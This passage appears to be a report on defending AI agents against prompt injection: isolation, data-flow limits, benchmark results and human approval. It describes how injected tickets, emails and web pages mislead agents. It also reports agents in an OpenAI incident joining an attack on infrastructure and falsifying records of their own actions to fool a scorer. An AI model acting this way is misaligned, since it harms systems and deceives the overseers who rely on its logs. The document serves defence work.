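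OpenAI had also run the agents without the safeguards it uses in its products. In a test it built afterwards, ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Some agents on the board refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active there once the attack was under way soon joined it. In OpenAI's account, an agent that declined to join called the attack "clearly unethical", though Green writes that those words came earlier from the agent that responded to "GO".

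OpenAI responded with more strongly isolated sandboxes and with network controls meant to stop one compromised service from opening a route to the internet. It now requires monitoring of the models' written reasoning in its higher-risk training and evaluation runs. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Green compares this training to spam filtering and antivirus software, which have never solved the problems of spam and malware.

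A developer can remove this channel by giving each sandbox its own copy of the package store. Making a shared store read-only may not be enough. Wijk and colleagues report that agents noticed one another because the store's cache showed which packages others had fetched. Separate copies take more storage and lose some of the speed of a shared cache, but that would hardly matter for a small shop that runs a few jobs a day.

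### A summary that a person acts on

A person is often the most privileged part of the system. Suppose a staff member asks the assistant whether to grant the refund requested in ticket 4821. The assistant, misled by the ticket, recommends the refund and says the courier has confirmed the loss. The staff member then opens the payment system and issues the refund by hand. The assistant has made no forbidden call, and the payment service has received a normal request from an authorised person.

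Checks on tool calls don't prevent this harm, because it comes from the text the model writes. NVIDIA's guidance on sandboxing leaves the user to deal with manipulated output. Users aren't very reliable at catching dangers even when an application warns them, and a model's recommendation usually comes without a warning. Anthropic found that people using Claude Code approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each as the number grew. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

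Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often while it worked. This can be a sensible way to supervise an agent whose steps are visible, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only the finished summary.

The map-reduce pattern limits the damage to some summaries. If a separate model answers yes or no to whether each of 400 tickets reports a late parcel, and ordinary code counts the yeses, one poisoned ticket can change the total by only one. If a single model reads all 400 tickets and writes the summary, the same ticket could change all of it. The pattern doesn't protect a recommendation about one ticket, because the attacker's ticket is the main evidence.

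For that case, the shop could have ordinary code fetch the delivery status from the courier and display it next to the recommendation. The staff member would then see a fact that neither the attacker nor the model had written. This works only for claims the shop can look up, so it wouldn't help with a customer's claim that a vase arrived broken.

Logs need the same care, because people use them to decide whether anything went wrong. Some of the OpenAI agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All the alterations were small, and the agents meant them for the automated scorer. An investigator would still be safer with a record that a gateway or proxy keeps where the agent can't alter it.

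### Limits that follow the data

The remedy in all these cases is to track where written data came from and apply the same limits to whatever uses it. A cautious rule, like those in FIDES and Flowsh, gives each file, note or message the combined label of everything the agent had read before writing it. Anything that later acts on it may do only what the policy allows for data with that label. The shop's spreadsheet came from a session that had opened tickets, so the accounts program could use it to update delivery dates but not bank accounts. The supplier would have to confirm a changed account number through a channel the ticket's author doesn't control.

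This extends CoSAI's rule for delegation, that authority must narrow each time one agent passes work to another. A delegated request can carry a token that defines its limits, but a spreadsheet or saved note usually has no such token, so the program that reads it acts with its own full authority. The program becomes a confused deputy, acting on text the attacker may have written weeks earlier.

A program may drop labels when it copies a file or converts it to another format, and most older programs can't read labels at all. A file's location can serve as a rough substitute. The shop could send everything the sandbox writes to one folder, and let the accounts program read only files that have passed through a small importer. The importer would accept only dates and parcel numbers.

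The cautious rule also has the drawback that made Biba's rule impractical. After a few months, nearly every note in the assistant's memory will derive from a customer's ticket. If the assistant loads them all, every session will start as untrusted, and staff will have to approve even routine refunds. The assistant could reduce the problem by loading most notes only when they are relevant to a ticket.

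Any label on the model's recommendation is lost when a staff member reads it and types in the refund. The payment service can still apply the same limits to that refund as it would to one from the assistant, including the cap on each order and the rule that money goes back only to the card used for the purchase.

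## How well do isolation designs hold up under test?

Many of the success rates quoted so far come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), so their value depends on how that benchmark works. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat system, a travel agency and a bank. Each contains invented emails, messages and accounts, and the agent has tools to read and change them.

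Each application has a suite of user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a list of attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every goal in the same suite, which gives 629 test cases:

| Suite | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
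| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each case, the attacker's text is placed in something the agent will read during the user's task, such as the body of an email. After the run, a short program inspects the simulated application to see whether the agent met the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues used ordinary code for this check because an injection that misleads the agent could also mislead a language model acting as judge.

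An attack counts as a success only if the agent completes the attacker's whole goal. One goal in the travel suite is to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of the two but never both, so its score for that goal is 0%, even though some of those runs did harm.

An assistant can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing to do its work, such as opening tickets that might contain injected instructions. AgentDojo therefore reports utility both with and without an attack. Under attack, a task counts as completed only if the agent also avoids the attacker's side effects.

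### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Most researchers test a defence with an attack text that came with AgentDojo and was written before the defence existed. An attack's success depends heavily on its wording. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, who created AgentDojo, getting one personal detail wrong in the attack text roughly halved its success rate. They designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add attacks aimed at particular defences, and did not intend the supplied texts to be a conclusive test.

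An adaptive attacker writes a text, tries it against the defended system, and uses the result to write a better one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) automated this loop in three ways and also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. For each of twelve published defences, they picked the method they thought most likely to work. They used plenty of computing power because they wanted to test whether a defence could be broken at all, not how efficiently.

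| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 96–100% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
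| A hidden test the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed every time; 95% for MELON |

The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The new rates aren't comparable across defences because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure. Two of the twelve, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly meant to stop users from getting harmful answers, which is a different problem from prompt injection.

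People still did better than the automated methods. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them. A defence that survives an automated attack may therefore still fail against a determined person.

A defense's score can depend heavily on the attacks used to test it. Meta SecAlign is a model trained to ignore instructions in data. Its developers reported that 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it, but Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% success rate on the same benchmark with different attacks.

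### Why checks on calls are a different target

All twelve defences are meant to keep the model from being misled or to detect the text that misleads it. None of them limits what a misled model can do, so their failure is weak evidence about how well gateways and sandboxes work.

An attacker can keep rewording an injected prompt until a detector accepts it. Rewording doesn't affect a cap on refunds, because the cap doesn't depend on the text of the support ticket. Against rules like this, the attacker has to find a harmful call that the rules allow, a mistake in the rules, or a language model in the defence that can change them.

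Suppose *a* is the share of cases in which the model attempts the attacker's action, and *b* is the share of those attempts that the check blocks. Then

attack success rate = *a* × (1 − *b*).

Rewording mainly raises *a*. If the attacker always misleads the model, *a* is 1 and the success rate is 1 − *b*, which depends on what the policy permits.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested the simple filter mentioned earlier, which removes the tools a task doesn't seem to need, and found that only 7.5% of attacks succeeded. But in 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools for the user's task are also enough for the attack. Even if the filter always chose the right tools, an attacker who always misled the model could succeed in those cases. That would be more than twice the measured rate, though still far below 90%.

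### The independent test of Progent

Progent, the gateway described earlier, combines the two kinds of defence, because a language model writes its rules and ordinary code enforces them. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested whether an adaptive attacker could exploit that model. They work for LaunchSafe, which sells agent-security tools built on the same general approach as Progent, so they have a commercial interest in a good result.

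The evaluation used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the policies. It paired the first eight user tasks from the banking, Slack and workspace suites with every attacker's goal, and was run three times. It left out the travel suite because the model kept getting stuck in long loops.

Their adaptive attack targeted the model that writes the policies. The injected text presented the attacker's action as routine and already approved, to try to get the model to add it to the permitted calls. The table gives the attack success rates.

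| Suite | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the average to about a sixth, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. All of that drop was in the Slack and workspace tasks, where the share roughly halved. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because writing and updating policies took extra calls.

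Oddly, the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording, meant to persuade the policy model, made the agent less likely to obey. The difference is also small. Given the number of cases in each suite, the percentages work out to 17 successes for the fixed attack and 13 for the adaptive one, out of 336 attempts each in banking and Slack.

The test shows that Progent withstood two attack texts on a weak model. Narisetty and colleagues did not try attacks that use only permitted tools, or attacks optimised with access to the model's internal workings. They say their result is consistent with the idea that checks on tool calls are harder to beat than detectors, but does not establish it.

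### A broader adaptive test

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models against a more capable attacker. A language model rewrote each injection over six rounds. Its only feedback was how often each earlier version had succeeded, and it was not told which defence was in use. The same injected text had to work across different user requests.

On GPT-4o-mini, rewriting the attack raised its success rate against the detector PIGuard from zero to 28.0%. Against Progent the rate was 7.7%, and rewriting gave no improvement over the fixed attack. DRIFT, another design, plans the permitted calls in advance but uses a language model to judge instructions that appear later. The success rate against it rose from 2.6% to 6.4%, which fits the idea that a model inside a defence is the part an attacker can exploit.

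Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences overall. They argue that rewording alone can't defeat CaMeL or their own design, ROPE, if the policies are correct, because both track where data came from. An attacker with more than six rounds and full knowledge of the policy might still find a mistake in it.

They also sorted the tasks by how far the user lets outside content decide what to do. With the PIGuard detector protecting GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified everything and in 54.2% when the content determined what to do. In the latter tasks, the attacker's text can look like ordinary data, which makes it hard to detect.

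Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11% for every type of task. Progent and DRIFT did so partly because their policies for vague requests often allowed only reading. If a manager at the shop asked the assistant to deal with the morning's tickets, a read-only policy would block legitimate refunds as well as fraudulent ones.

### What a zero can mean

In the workspace result of the Progent test, the attack success rate was 0% with Progent, but it was also 0% without any defence. The low score is therefore not evidence that the boundary held, because there were no successful attacks for Progent to stop. In the formula, *a* was zero, so the result would be the same for any value of *b*.

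In a typical run that Narisetty and colleagues examined, the user asked how many appointments they had on a certain day, and one calendar entry contained the injected instructions. The agent read the entry, ignored the instructions and answered the question. Unlike the banking and Slack tasks, this one only required reading, and the researchers think small models tend to resist injections in such tasks.

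This result alone doesn't show that the model was robust. The attack may have been weak, and a different text might have worked. Some of the attacker's goals may also have been too hard for the model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can test whether a goal is too hard by giving it to the model as an ordinary user request. Narisetty and colleagues found that the model could achieve three of the six workspace goals when asked directly, so inability doesn't explain the whole result.

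The banking and Slack results provide better evidence about the boundary. If the model attempted the attacker's action as often with Progent as without it, Progent blocked about 90% of attempts in banking and 81% in Slack. These figures are only estimates, because Progent's error messages may also have changed what the agent tried next.

Old attacks are less useful for testing defences on newer models. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so almost any defence added to that model would appear to work. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that none of a selection of existing attack cases succeeded against a recent model, with or without a defence.

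The same study then generated new cases. Without a defence, 17.5% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, 2.5% succeeded, and the system completed 27.5% of tasks. All the published rates are multiples of 2.5%, so there may have been only about 40 cases and one successful attack against CaMeL. This result is still more informative than the zeros, because attacks on the undefended model succeeded often enough for a defence to make a difference.

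Stronger attacks would test isolation designs better. However, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) notes that researchers can rarely rerun published adaptive attacks on new models because most developers withhold their code or attack models for fear of misuse.

A tester can also measure the boundary directly, by recording each attempt that the check blocks or by assuming that the attacker controls the model completely. Kim and colleagues made that assumption, which sets *a* to 1, when they tested Flowsh. None of their 40 attacks succeeded. This result is therefore evidence about the boundary, although it covers only the attacks they thought of.

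### When a blocked attempt may count as a success

The opposite mistake is to treat the model's attempted actions as failures of the boundary. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work entirely through terminal commands. Progent and CaMeL normally check structured tool calls, so the researchers had to adapt them. Their version of Progent split each command into parts and compared these with an allowlist derived from the user's task. Their version of CaMeL kept the principle of fixing a data-flow policy in advance but left out the interpreter and quarantined model.

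Neither version measurably reduced attacks on any of five models. With Progent, the attack rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. Progent also cut the task completion rate by roughly two-thirds to three-quarters on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it.

These rates came from a language model that judged the record of each run, including the agent's reasoning. It was instructed to count any sign that the agent was following the injection, even partially. If the agent decided to obey the attacker and the check then blocked the command, the judge could still have counted a successful attack. The score may therefore be closer to *a* than to *a* × (1 − *b*), and the 27.1% is not a reliable measure of the share of attacks that did damage.

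Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptations, which seems right given how much of CaMeL they left out. Even so, their result is a useful warning about moving a defence from structured tool calls to terminal commands, which are much harder to check.

### Tasks that change as the agent works

AgentDojo may also understate how much isolation reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks, because few of its tasks depend on what the agent reads. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way.

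Their own benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and 560 test cases. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and to follow a legitimate instruction from an outside source. For example, an online shop may refuse a payment until the buyer enters a code it has just emailed. The average task takes about seven steps, compared with three or four in AgentDojo, and the agent can choose from 33 tools instead of 20.

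Li and colleagues tested ten defences, including four that restrict the agent's actions. The table gives the results for an older model and a newer one. The figures for tasks completed come from runs without an attack.

| Design | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Attacks succeeding, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks succeeding, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.3% | 37.8% | 71.7% | 0.9% |
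| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 28.3% | 0.2% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks on any of the twelve models tested, because the tasks need steps that couldn't be known when its planner wrote the program. The tool filter fails for a similar reason. It may remove the email tool because buying something doesn't seem to require email, and then the agent can't read an emailed code.

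Progent can revise its policy during a task, but it did not reliably assign the right permissions across so many tools. Its mistakes built up over long runs until it blocked almost everything useful. DRIFT kept more utility on both of these models, but still lost much of it.

In these tests, Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, because the agents otherwise often stopped to ask. User approvals can make a big difference on tasks like these, as they did for FIDES on the ReplanInject benchmark, but the user then has to spot the malicious requests.

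On Sonnet 4.5, the four designs lowered utility by 43 to 72 percentage points to prevent an attack that succeeded less than 1% of the time without them. The attack was AgentDojo's standard text, which Li and colleagues think developers have probably trained newer models to resist. Li and colleagues' own attack raised the undefended rate to 3.0%, and they acknowledge that their attacks are still weak against the newest models. The Sonnet 4.5 figures are therefore good evidence of how much utility the defences lose on such tasks, but poor evidence of how much protection they provide.

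Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on their own benchmark of tasks that depend on what the agent reads, and also found that none combined strong protection, high utility and short delays. Those that controlled the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent, or refused so early that they were useless for complex tasks.

### Why CaMeL's utility varies so much

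Even on AgentDojo, where most tasks suit it, the share of tasks CaMeL completes varies widely between tests. Its developers reported 77%, and *Trident* later reported 42% to 46%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which also presents a rival design, reports 29.9% (29 of 97 tasks). No attack succeeded against CaMeL in any of the three tests. In the *SecureClaw* test, Progent completed 60.8% of tasks and let through 3.8% of attacks.

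Tool descriptions can affect test results, as can the choice of planning model. CaMeL's planner writes the code that handles a tool's output before the tool runs, so the description needs to specify the output's format. AgentDojo's standard descriptions omit the format because an ordinary agent can get it from the output itself. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL's developers added the missing formats for their original evaluation, and that both single-agent and multi-agent versions need them to reach reasonable utility.

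A test that omits these formats will therefore understate how well CaMeL can perform. The shop would need to supply them only once for each tool, which would take modest work, such as recording that an order lookup returns a status and a price. This wouldn't help with AgentDyn's tasks, where the planner is missing a step rather than a format.

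## Which boundaries are practical for which application?

CaMeL can't add a step partway through a task. This limit rules it out for an agent that shops online but hardly matters for a program that only looks up delivery dates. A developer choosing boundaries therefore has to start with what the application does, and two short design rules from 2025 can help.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

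Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It takes in untrusted content, by any route that could bring an attacker's text or images to the model.
- It can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

Willison argues that the only way to stay safe is to avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Vendors usually fix a reported leak by blocking the route the data took, but they can't protect users who combine tools from different sources. A single tool can also provide all three. For example, a GitHub connector could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, read private projects, and publish proposed changes containing the private data.

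Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three within a single session should not run autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". An agent may also change configuration partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate and gain access to internal systems.

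A new session starts with an empty context, but this only helps if nothing untrusted carries over from earlier sessions. With the false note about refunds in the shop assistant's memory, the next session would have property A before anyone opened a ticket.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because "changing state" covers damage other than theft. But he objected to Meta's diagram labelling the combination of A and C "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can act on it may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any system that matters, so an agent without B could act only somewhere like a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading resolves the objection, but developers must then correctly identify which systems are sensitive.

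### The support assistant under both rules

The shop's assistant has all three properties under either rule. It can't avoid untrusted text, because its job is to read strangers' tickets. Without the order database, it could answer only general questions, such as how long customers have to return a parcel. The practical choice is to give up property C, so that the assistant drafts replies and refunds, and a staff member sends them.

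The trifecta doesn't cover one of the shop's main risks. If the shop removed the mail tool and displayed the assistant's output as plain text, an attacker would have no obvious way to extract data, but a poisoned ticket could still trigger a refund. The Rule of Two covers this risk because the payment service is a sensitive system and a refund changes state.

Neither rule accounts for how much the assistant can access. With the shop's limits on lookups, mail recipients and refunds, the assistant still has all three properties, even though an attacker could obtain little beyond their own data. The rules help spot a dangerous design quickly, but the shop also has to consider whose records each tool can reach.

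Meta's AI-assisted tool for recovering Instagram accounts lacked that check, and attackers exploited it to have password-reset links sent to addresses that nobody had verified. The Decoder reports that the campaign compromised up to 20,225 accounts over nearly seven weeks. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the company discovered the flaw on May 31. It disabled the chatbot, cancelled the links and made affected users reset their passwords.

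The attackers simply asked the chatbot for what they wanted. The tool seems to have had all three properties in Meta's own rule, so under that rule it needed supervision. A check in the recovery service would have taken less work than having a person read every request, since ordinary code can refuse to send a link to an address that isn't already on the account. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the attackers said their method failed on accounts with a second login factor, which is also a check outside the chatbot.

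### Four applications compared

The table applies the earlier designs to four typical applications. The question answerer helps staff search company documents and sales records.

| Application | Remove | Make read-only | Separate | Put behind a check | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answerer | Mail, code runner, open web access | Documents and database | Collections for different departments | The asker's rights, the cost of each query, links and images in answers | False answers |
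| Support assistant | Web browsing, code runner | Order database, procedure notes | Reading tickets from issuing refunds | Ownership of the order, refund total and card, mail recipient | False refund claims, misleading advice to staff |
| Coding agent | Credentials for live systems | Settings files, anything needed outside the project | Code execution, in a sandbox | Outgoing connections, changes to shared code | Harmful code that people later run, leaks through approved sites |
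| Office assistant | Payment tools, automatic loading of outside images | Folders the task doesn't change | Reading strangers' mail from sending mail | New recipients, file sharing, deletions | Leaks to permitted recipients, bad approvals |

A read-only database role limits the question answerer least, because it only needs to read data. The role also prevents accidents. Van hamme and colleagues imagine a developer asking an agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The model writes a query that leaves out the "unpaid" condition, so customers who have paid get cancellation notices and the payment system tries to refund them. A read-only role lowers the risk score for this scenario from 6 to 3. A container would make no difference, because the agent needs access to the database.

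Read-only access can still cause an outage if one very large query overloads a database that the company's website also uses. Van hamme and colleagues recommend limiting how long queries can run and estimating the resources each query will need before it runs.

Web access is harder to make safe. Willison (2026) describes a leak in Claude's chat product, which can draw on memories of past conversations. Its web tool could open addresses the user had typed, search results, and links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site where Claude's choice of links revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the leak by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages, which also makes it less useful for research. A company could avoid the problem by running two question-answering services, one with access to private records and the other with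 access to the web.

For a coding agent, Meta suggests giving up property A by filtering everything the agent reads by author. This could work inside a company that writes most of its own code. It works much less well for an agent that relies on public packages and documentation, so developers of such agents mostly use a sandbox to limit B and C. If the agent needs credentials, Willison recommends credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits.

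The office assistant is the hardest of the four applications to isolate, because people want it to read any message, open any file and write to anyone. Meta's example, Email-Bot, could read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The last option keeps most of the assistant's usefulness.

Even email sent only to the user can leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. If a message contained an external image, opening the message could send data to an attacker, including download links for the user's files. Restricting recipients may therefore not prevent leaks if the mail program loads external images.

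OpenAI took a broader approach with Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, released in June 2026. It limits the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker, but doesn't stop injected text from affecting an answer. Willison approves because the limits don't rely on another model's judgement. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, says the mode disables some functions and is meant for people at elevated risk, so most users presumably won't use it.

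### When a person has to approve

Most of these designs use human approval, usually where a fixed rule would be too restrictive. How well it works depends on how carefully the person reads what they are approving.

Claude Code originally required approval for every write, command and network connection, and Anthropic says approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Users approved about 93% of the prompts. Adding an operating-system sandbox, where commands run without approval, cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

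Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate for permission prompts at 97%. To test how carefully people read the prompts, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

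The testers had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic was promoting an alternative to manual approval, so people at work may well do better than 13.6%. The fall during long sessions is harder to dismiss, and it fits the findings of *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear.

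Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a classifier to review each action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same study. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But only about 0.09% succeeded against its latest models without auto mode, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study and doubts that it could detect a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal part of the job.

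Approval works better when the person approving an action can see what it will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Injected text leads the agent to build a report from the raw invoices instead. When the agent asks to send the report, the recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that the report was built from raw invoices.

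They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
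| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. People using the best prompt still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a study where half of all requests were unsafe. At the shop, where nearly all requests are harmless, staff would probably be less alert.

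These results favour a few informative requests over many small ones. An application can ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step, an option that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies in ACE and in the coding agent Devin. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably have nothing to do with security, but they suggest that people read the plans. But a plan can't show the values that an injection will supply later, so the shop would still need its checks on order numbers and refunds.

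*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that approval prompts show whether an action can be undone. The shop could let the assistant look up orders and save drafts, and ask staff only about refunds and unusual messages. Each refund request could show the order, earlier refunds and the courier's delivery status. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves.

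### Why Anthropic changed Cowork

When the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude couldn't help find the fault. Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine so that Claude could still reply. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks code inside it can reach.

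Local MCP servers were moved out of the virtual machine partly because some of them needed other programs on the user's computer. All of them were also harder to audit inside the virtual machine, and updates to it could break the software they depended on.

Companies' security software still can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, because the whole machine shows up as a single process. Anthropic advises other developers to discuss this problem with customers early. A company that must monitor its computers in real time may prefer an operating-system sandbox, whose processes run on the host, even though a kernel bug would be more dangerous there.

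### Local and remote tools

A company can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin its version, so the tool stays the same until someone updates it. A remote tool runs on its operator's server, and the operator can change it at any time after the company has approved it. A company that approves a remote tool is therefore trusting how the operator will run it in the future, as well as how it behaves now. Sean Goedecke compares connecting to a remote tool's server with adding a third-party software library that nobody can audit.

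Anthropic keeps reviewing the remote tools in its own directory and advises users to treat all others as untrusted. It suggests trying these other tools with fake data first, which limits the damage a malicious tool can do. Such a test can expose a tool that is already malicious, but not one that becomes malicious later.

A local tool runs on the user's computer and may be able to read its files, while a remote tool receives only what the application sends, so local tools aren't automatically safer. It makes sense to run a pinned local tool in a sandbox with only the files it needs, and to put a remote tool behind a gateway that limits what it receives and returns.

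The courier's parcel tracker is a remote tool. The shop's gateway could send it only a parcel number, and accept only a delivery date and a status from a fixed list. It could also keep a copy of the tool's description and stop using the tool if the description changes. The courier could still return a false date, but a change on its server could not expose customer records or put new instructions in the assistant's prompt.

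Anthropic scans the results of even trusted tools, because pinning a tool doesn't make its output trustworthy. The scanning adds delay and misses some attacks.

### How much flexibility to give up

The case for structural limits is that the model has no internal boundary between instructions and data, a problem that *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also identifies. Any firm limit must therefore be outside the model. Willison adds that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because a determined attacker will look for the remaining 1%. A structural limit, such as withholding the mail tool, holds however persuasive the attacker is.

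The opposing argument is that people adopt agents for jobs they can't specify in advance. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. It reports that designs with separate models are hard to keep flexible and that deterministic rules need exact policies. None of the 21 fully combined low user effort, formally grounded policies and deterministic enforcement. The five commercial agents it covers tended either to interrupt users often or to rely on automatic reviewers that users could barely inspect or control.

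Meta concedes that its rule doesn't suit some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, where stopping for approval would defeat the purpose. The measured losses on changing tasks support this objection, and so does the way people use agents. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. A slightly weaker limit that people tolerate may therefore prevent more harm than a stricter one they turn off.

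The disagreement matters less for routine work. The shop knows what a refund is and who may receive one, so fixed limits have little downside beyond the time needed to write them. A coding agent's work is less predictable, but the agent can have wide freedom inside a sandbox with firm limits on files and connections, and a person can review the finished code. An office assistant with full access to mail and files has no comparable limits. Its owner must either have a person approve its drafts or accept the risk that instructions in one email will make it send private files to a stranger.
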